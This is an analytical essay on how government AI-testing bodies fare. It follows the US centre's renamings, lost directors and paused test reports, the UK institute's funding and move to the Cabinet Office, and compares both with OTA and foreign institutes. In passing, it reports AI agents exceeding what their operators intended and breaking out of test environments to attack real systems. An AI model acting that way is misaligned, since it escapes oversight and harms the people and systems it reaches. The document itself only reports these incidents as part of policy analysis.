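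The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work and are safe to use, and by law must put its annual reports to Congress online. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office to save money. Its staff fell by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). By August 2026 the office had also taken its public reports off its website, including some that had been available for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them.

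A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. The risk is real and would justify withholding some details, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw every report, including old ones that adversaries could already have copied.

Two Democrats on the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Terrill it was "suspicious" that the cuts came before a proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget. He pointed to the planned Golden Dome missile shield, whose space-based interceptors he expects to do badly in realistic tests. OTA had become unpopular for raising similar doubts about an earlier missile shield.

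The Pentagon still lists a director for the testing office, and the office's statute is still in force, so it would count as surviving in Lewis's data. But the law did not prevent the office from losing staff, and so far it has not kept the reports public. The office is similar to an AI safety institute because its main product is test results that powerful people may not want to hear.

Counts of closures leave out agencies that survive but lose some of their functions. In 2010 the new British government considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, an independent regulator. It kept the agency but moved food labelling and checks on authenticity back to ministers' departments. Greasley and Hanretty recount that when horse meat later turned up in meals labelled as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

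Carpenter and Lewis deliberately left out agencies that had stopped operating but still existed on paper. They argued that such cases are rare and that deep budget cuts often come shortly before a formal closure. If so, most of these agencies would still enter the data, only a little late. But a list of formal closures can't show how rare such cases are, and an agency with a statute may stay on paper for decades, as OTA has.

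The omission may also make statutes look more protective than they are. If a law prevents a hostile president from abolishing an agency, he can still cut its staff or leave its top post empty, but in a study of formal closures the agency would count as saved by the statute. A fairer test would be to track each agency's staff, budget, leadership and publications every year, and see whether statutory agencies also kept more of these than other agencies did after a change of president.

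## The US AI centre: creation, renaming and loss of independence

The US AI centre has never closed, so it would count as a survivor in any study of formal closures. But during 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its test results and started to answer informally to the White House. Congress did not vote on any of these changes, because no law establishes the centre or sets its tasks.

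### From safety institute to standards centre

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute to carry out part of it. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had long experience of testing and little stake in party politics. But the institute never had OTA's independence, because NIST answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, and either the secretary or the president could reorganise the institute without asking Congress.

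Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions other departures but gives no number. Even so, the staff has grown from about a dozen at the start to the roughly 30 that Gold reported for CNN in August 2026, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Some of those who left may be hard to replace. In July 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A month later Gold described him as its former senior technical adviser.

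On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says he "re-established" it. FedScoop saw the new name as a sign of a move away from "safety" and towards rapid development, but found the centre's main role largely unchanged. It would still evaluate AI systems and act as a point of contact for the industry.

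Lutnick changed the centre's priorities. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him on its new focus, "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre was also to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two further tasks: guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These tasks make the centre a promoter of the industry whose products it tests, a role Congress never gave OTA.

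A week before the announcement, Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it". In Lewis's data, a change of party raised the risk of closure. The new name and remit may have helped the body survive this change, because Lutnick could now present a Biden creation as his own.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources and quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

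The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts are compatible because the department's does not explain why it changed its mind.

The political dispute is a likelier reason than a general rule about conflicts of interest. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. A director who used to work for a company whose models the centre tests still has a possible conflict.

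His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning. An official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on 30 June, also became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. An acting head who also runs NIST has limited time for a unit of 30 people, and may be reluctant to start a dispute that a successor would have to resolve.

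### The end of published test reports

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would give it early access to their models. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to the Miami Herald. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Sources told Gold that the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. Officials also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

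Trump signed the order on 2 June. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, but not the centre, to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a 9 June Wall Street Journal report that officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order.

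The administration had not settled who should do the testing. Gold found that some officials wanted to route it through the NSA, while others thought that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

Keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. But the pause covered the centre's reports in general, and some of those had served the administration's own policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the centre to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of how closely Chinese models followed the Communist Party's positions.

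Congress's questions came from both parties and began before August, the date ABC News gives. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the centre for revealing security weaknesses in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so that American businesses could avoid them. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

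The August letter came from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and the senior member of his party on the House committee that studies competition with China. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the removal of two directors, the deleted documents on company agreements and the block on test reports, and wanted answers by 1 September. He also worried that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The letter goes further than the evidence in treating Fall's departure as another dismissal by the White House. The Commerce Department described it as a resignation.

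The pause had at least one exception. In July NIST posted a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that the centre had written with the British institute. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have been more willing to publish bad news about a Chinese model than about an American one. The British institute's involvement may also have mattered, because the White House could not order a foreign government body to keep quiet.

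### A third name and a new reporting line

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order applies across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST updated its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the 2025 change, this one brought no new remit and was part of a government-wide change in vocabulary.

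Changes in who supervised the centre mattered more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

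In the same story, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, the month Burns lost his job. If this is right, the White House shared control of the centre before the public reports stopped. It would also explain why Budd wrote to the two men in June and only sent Lutnick a copy.

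Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources for both stories are anonymous, and neither story establishes that the three officials had moved. But the accounts came from different news organisations and describe the same shift. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine than a formal transfer, because there may be no document to request and nobody outside can tell whether an instruction came from the Commerce Department or from the president's staff.

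### Influence on findings, prominence and money

Critics told the Associated Press that the executive might be politicising decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

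The argument about prominence has some support. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models temporarily. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. A handful of presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision among themselves. Those advisers might have listened more to technical staff who worked alongside them. Johnson, however, wrote that summer that the White House had elevated the centre's work as a key means of judging which models were a real advance. Both accounts could be true if officials wanted the test results but did not treat them as decisive.

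So far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the centre's findings, but such evidence would now be hard to find. While the centre published its reports, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests of the same model. When the Pentagon attacked OTA's 1984 paper on missile defence, anyone could read the paper and judge the criticism. The centre's supervisors could make a similar complaint about one of its tests before anyone else had seen the result.

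The hoped-for money has not arrived. For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, the same sum it started with. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, whereas Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the centre. Transformer counts about $15 million for the centre because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The two ratios therefore imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and a little under $90 million. Because the loan is temporary, $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can rely on. Adjusted for inflation, OTA's last full budget was more than three times as large.

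A president can ask for more money, but Congress has to appropriate it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and they may hesitate to enlarge a unit that takes instructions from Trump's staff. The next president may also see the unit as Trump's.

### The Obernolte bill

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also sponsors the latest bill to revive OTA. The act would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

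Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, favoured more money too, but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer instead cites a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million in this case. Its sources said the rule had stopped the larger amounts before any formal amendment. This differs from Roll Call's account, but both agree that the committee put off the question of money.

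The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and either join another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Some members have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. They worry that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a duty to report that a profitable model is dangerous. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let the centre do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

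The bill had not become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House was about to recess until early November, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. A unanimous committee vote shows that nobody objected strongly to the bill, but it does not oblige the House leadership to schedule a floor vote.

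### Larger bills for a regulator

Meanwhile, Obernolte had been working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have authorised $100 million for the centre, moved it out of NIST and had it license private organisations to audit AI models. It would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most Democrats found that clause too broad, and in Transformer's view it had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

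The two sponsors then introduced the part on the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Three members of the House released the outline of a further bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

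*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main power | Status on 4 December 2026 |
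|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte (Republican) | The centre, as now | None over companies | Approved in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release | Proposed |
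| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft |

These bills would affect the centre very differently. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would give the government a regulator, but private organisations would do the testing that is now the centre's main work. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, defends this approach in a statement on the original FRONTIER Act in Capitol Releases, arguing that a competitive market of verifiers will work better than fixed rules because AI moves faster than any law. The arrangement might spare the government from hiring scarce experts, but it would give the centre's present staff less to do.

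The SAFE AI Act would do the most for the centre, letting it require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. Becoming a regulator could make the centre more durable, since British regulators lasted longer than bodies that represented consumers or other groups. But it would also give AI companies, some of which now support the centre, a reason to oppose it.

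The proposals that would do the most for the centre have the narrowest support. Obernolte's modest bill passed its committee without opposition, while the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. All of the proposals will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The centre and OTA compared

| | OTA before 1995 | US centre in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
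| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Decisions of the executive |
| Who controlled it | Board with equal numbers from each party | Commerce secretary and, informally, White House officials |
| Head | Chosen by the board for up to six years | Chosen by the executive; acting head since July |
| Main users | Congressional committees | Executive agencies and AI companies |
| Right to publish | In the act, with exceptions for secrecy | None in law; officials paused reports in June |

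OTA's statute did not save it, but it meant that those who wanted to close it had to win votes in public. The US centre lost its director, its public reports and some of its independence from the White House without a vote, and Congress learned about much of this from newspapers. A statute would not necessarily have prevented these losses, since the Pentagon's weapons-testing office has one and still withdrew its public reports.

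The lack of a board made the centre easier to control, and the executive can now decide on its own whether to withhold a report. On OTA's governing board, a party that disliked a report needed at least one vote from the other side to stop it. An AI centre with a similar board might still have withheld reports for security reasons, but members of both parties would have known what was in them.

The centre has a broad range of users, but they all answer to the same president and so cannot protect it from him. Its national security task force includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. OTA served rival parties and both chambers of Congress, so each could protect it from the others.

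The centre's supporters outside the executive are more useful. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have written letters or bills on its behalf, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Gold found that much of the industry wanted the centre to be the government's natural point of contact. OTA had no comparable support from companies in 1995, but its defenders could force a recorded vote and came close to winning. The centre's defenders have mostly had to write letters. Budd could ask the White House to resume publication but could not cite a law that required it.

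## The UK institute and those of other countries

The British institute has no more basis in law than the American one, but British governments have treated it much better. By late 2026 it had several times as much money and a budget plan that ran to 2030, and the prime minister had quoted its warnings to Parliament. It had also survived two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and the end of the ministry that housed it.

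### From taskforce to institute

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the taskforce that became the institute and gave it around £100 million. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that the state should test models itself because developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. It adds that only governments could run tests that bore on national security, because these required "very sensitive knowledge". Sunak's government also promised to continue the taskforce's funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

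The institute grew quickly. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, had announced an office in San Francisco and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

Labour won the general election that July. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, could have closed the institute without asking Parliament. Instead he commissioned a plan for AI from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare an international summit on AI safety. Clifford recommended that the government "continue to support and grow" the institute, and in January 2025 the government agreed.

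### The promised statute

In its response to Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government promised to confirm the institute's funding in the coming spending reviews, consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models, and "establish AISI as a statutory body". All three promises were in a single entry, with a timeline of spring 2025.

The government settled the institute's funding in June 2025, but by November 2026 the institute still had no statute. That month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs, reported that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain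 models.

One likely reason for the delay is that a bill for the institute would force ministers to decide what powers it should have. A short act could set out its tasks and give it a legal existence outside any ministry, but MPs would try to add powers over companies. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which quotes him, proposes changes to a cybersecurity bill, such as ways of reporting AI incidents and near misses, but no law for the institute.

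### A new name and a narrower remit

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The government's release, reprinted as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Kyle told Parliament ten days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He did not need a vote to change the institute's tasks because no law set them out.

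The institute was to have a new team on criminal misuse of AI and to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the change as a move from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting crime and security threats. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticises the military connection. It argues that the leading AI models are themselves a threat to national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and because companies were already building them into defence systems.

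The institute changed less than its new name suggested. The founding paper had already justified a state institute on national security grounds, and the early tests covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute also kept studying subjects well outside crime and defence. In June 2026, for instance, it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

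### Money and staff

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until 2026, published its research budgets in October 2025. It gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to March 2030 (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.33 to the pound, these amounts are $88 million and $80 million, which probably explains why American journalists compared the US centre with two different British figures.

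A four-year settlement is long for such a body, since OTA had to win its money every year, but this one was not generous. It began with a 9 per cent cut and then stayed flat, so with 2 per cent inflation the last year's money would buy about 6 per cent less than the first year's. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than prices over the same period. The ministry described the institute's money as enough "to maintain current operations", called all its figures a guide, and reserved the right to move funds away from work that did not meet its expectations.

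In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's funding for the four years to March 2030 will rise by half, to £360 million, if it receives all of the new money by then. The same package funded an AI Biosecurity Lab and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will work on subjects close to the institute's, so critics may eventually accuse one of the three of duplicating the others.

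The institute recruits from the same small pool as companies that pay far more. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered senior researchers up to £145,000. Less than half of this was ordinary civil service salary. The rest was an allowance for technical skills, which let the ministry pay more without changing other staff's pay scales. This seems to have worked, as the institute had over 100 technical staff by 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top specialists to government despite the lower pay. It also calls these people the institute's most critical asset and warns against spreading them too thinly.

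### Closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as Labour prime minister in 2026, broke up DSIT that July. The ministry had lasted a little over three years, as Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* notes. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities would cause more uncertainty and a loss of focus, just as the ministry had recovered from the disruption of being set up. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

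The move also brought the institute's former leaders closer to power. Ollie Ilott, its former director, became head of the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts in September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

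Leung's double role gave the institute direct access to the prime minister, whereas OTA never had such access to the people who set its budget. But the two jobs can conflict. Narayan thanked her both for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Someone helping a government attract AI companies may find it awkward to tell those companies that their models are dangerous. The Cabinet Office as a whole now has this problem, because it also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service.

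The US centre's officials also came under closer control from the top in 2026. That arrangement was informal and became public through anonymous sources, whereas Burnham's government published a fact sheet.

### Who decides what it publishes

In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the institute as a directorate (an ordinary division) of its ministry. Its staff are civil servants and a minister answers for them in Parliament, so ministers can stop a publication. Unlike OTA's governing board, this arrangement gives the opposition no say.

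In practice the institute publishes a good deal, including unflattering material that it would have had reason to withhold if it wanted only to look competent. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond what their operators intended. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the institute had reported one such incident itself, as had OpenAI and Anthropic.

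The clearest example of how publication works at the top of government is the letter that the institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, which said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The next day he read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs and said he would make it public that afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that he asked the institute to publish the letter, and both offices published it that day.

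This was a far better outcome for the public than the American pause on test reports. But in both countries the head of the executive, or people working for him, made the decision. Burnham also had good reason to want this letter in the newspapers, because Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he had promised to put AI at the top of its agenda. A harder test would be a report that an AI system was unsafe when his own departments were about to adopt it. No comparable case is publicly known.

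### Why it survived and grew

The institute's survival in 2024 is not very surprising, because most British arm's-length bodies of its age stay open. At the closure rate that Greasley and Hanretty found for these bodies, roughly four in five would last three years, even after a change of governing party. The institute was more exposed to a new minister's plans than they are, however, because it sits closer to ministers.

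Its growth is more unusual. Politicians attribute it to cross-party support. When Burnham read out the letter, he credited his Conservative predecessor Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. MPs from three parties praised the institute in the committee's report. This is good evidence that no large party wants to close it. But the US centre also has supporters in both parties, and its regular budget has not grown. Cross-party support probably protected the British institute from closure without determining its size.

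The security remit came too late to explain why the institute survived the election. Kyle announced it seven months after Labour took office and a month after the government had agreed to keep and expand the institute. It also didn't bring more money at first, since the next settlement was slightly smaller than the budget for that year. The US centre took on a similar remit in June 2025 and gained nothing from it. The remit may have mattered more in 2026, when the chancellor listed the £120 million under "AI Security" next to new spending on cyber defence. But by then AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real systems, and the government might well have paid for more testing whatever the institute was called.

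Early money explains more, because the British institute started with more than ten times as much as the American one, so most of the present gap existed from the beginning. The money paid for a working team before the election, so Starmer inherited specialists he would have struggled to rehire, along with testing software and agreements with other governments. The taskforce would have been much easier to close in its first months. If agencies are most at risk at around five years, as Carpenter and Lewis found in the United States, a strong start matters because it gives an agency something to show by then.

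But early funding was a choice, and Britain's form of government made it easier. A prime minister with a majority can decide on an institute and expect Parliament to approve the money. In the United States, the Biden administration announced its institute and then depended on Congress for the budget. The British prime minister is the institute's main user and also controls its funding, so a finding that alarms the prime minister can lead directly to a larger budget. OTA's work, by contrast, convinced committee staff who had no vote on its appropriation. But the prime minister can also cut the British institute's budget just as quickly, and the institute has no other patron.

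Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest that the UK institute could gain defenders by supporting Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The institute would maintain its Inspect software as a shared standard and help the government set requirements for suppliers. The government counts 12,500 jobs in this industry and the organisations around it. Firms that built their business on Inspect would have a reason to defend the institute, much as learned societies defended POST. The drawback is that the institute would be promoting an industry as well as doing research, and ministers would have to widen its remit to allow this.

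### Legal forms in other countries

Most other governments have also founded their institutes by executive decision. The main difference is where they put them. Japan placed its institute in an agency that promotes information technology, and Canada and Australia chose their industry ministries. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a new organisation itself. India's institute is a similar network of universities and research centres, funded from a larger national programme for AI.

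| Body | Legal basis | Host | Money and its end date | Who can hold back a publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Government decision, 2023 | Cabinet Office | £60 million a year to March 2030, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Ministers |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | State-funded electronics research institute (ETRI) | State contribution, set each year | Host institute and science ministry |
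| Japan | Government decision, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Through the host agency, year by year | Host agency and the ministries involved |
| Canada | Government decision, 2024 | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Industry ministry for its own tests; funded academics publish separately |
| Singapore | Government designation, 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre, granted in 2022 | University centre and its funders |
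| India | Government decision, 2025 | Network under the IndiaAI Mission | Share of a five-year programme approved in 2024 | Technology ministry and member institutions |
| France | Government decision, 2025 | None of its own; the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it | Budgets of its member bodies | Steering ministries and member bodies |
| Australia | Government decision, 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Industry department |
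| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act, 2024 | European Commission | EU budget; the present seven-year plan ends in 2027 | Commission, within the act's confidentiality rules |

The last column depends on where each body is housed, since a unit inside a ministry or agency can publish only what its parent organisation allows. University researchers usually have more freedom, which is an advantage of the Singaporean model and of Canada's grants to academics. But much of the most sensitive testing requires secret information, and researchers who receive it from a government must accept limits on what they publish.

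The French and Indian arrangements would be hard to close in the way Congress closed OTA, because the member bodies have their own budgets and staff and would carry on. For the same reason, if the members put their own work first, such a network could fade without anyone deciding to end it, as the Italian parliament's technology assessment committee seems to have done.

South Korea has gone furthest towards a statutory institute. It opened an AI safety institute inside the research institute ETRI in November 2024, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The act lists the tasks of an AI safety institute. It allows the science minister to operate one and the state to contribute to its costs, but requires neither. A future minister could leave the institute without staff and still comply with the act, much as Congress has left OTA without money since 1996.

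In June 2025 South Koreans elected a president from the party that had been in opposition when the institute opened, and the institute continued. The statute can explain little of this, because it did not come into force until January 2026. The United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea have each changed their governing party since founding an institute, and all three institutes still exist. Their survival fits the British statistics better than the American ones, but three institutes over so short a time are weak evidence for either.

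### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office does some of the same testing but is a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up within one of its departments by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act then made the Commission responsible for supervising companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the office does this work. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

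The law protects the office's work more firmly than the office itself. The Commission could rename the office or merge it with another unit, but someone would still have to enforce the act until the European Parliament and the member states' governments changed it. By contrast, a British minister who loses interest in testing can stop funding it. Regulators were also among the bodies less likely to be closed in Greasley and Hanretty's data.

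But powers of this kind provoke opposition. A company facing a European fine has every reason to lobby for a weaker act, while one that dislikes a British test can decline the next one and has little reason to campaign against the institute. The European office also has to follow legal procedures before it acts against a company, whereas the British institute can start helping with a test as soon as the company agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the British institute as a possible honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. That role would be harder if the institute also imposed fines.

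### The international network

The institutes first formed links through agreements between pairs of countries. The AI Security Institute announced a partnership with France's Inria in February 2024 and one with the new US institute that April. Under the US partnership, the two institutes would test models jointly and share access to them. The AI Security Institute says it agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on evaluation methods and share findings.

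Governments agreed to form a wider network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", which the British and American bodies had already removed from their names.

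The renaming suggests that the network adapts to its members' governments more than it restrains them, and the American record suggests the same. The US institute chaired the first meeting but still lost its director, its name and later its freedom to publish, and no treaty obliged the US government to consult the other members. Foreign colleagues had also been unable to save the Danish board.

The agreement between Britain and the United States did not bind either government when their interests differed. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days.

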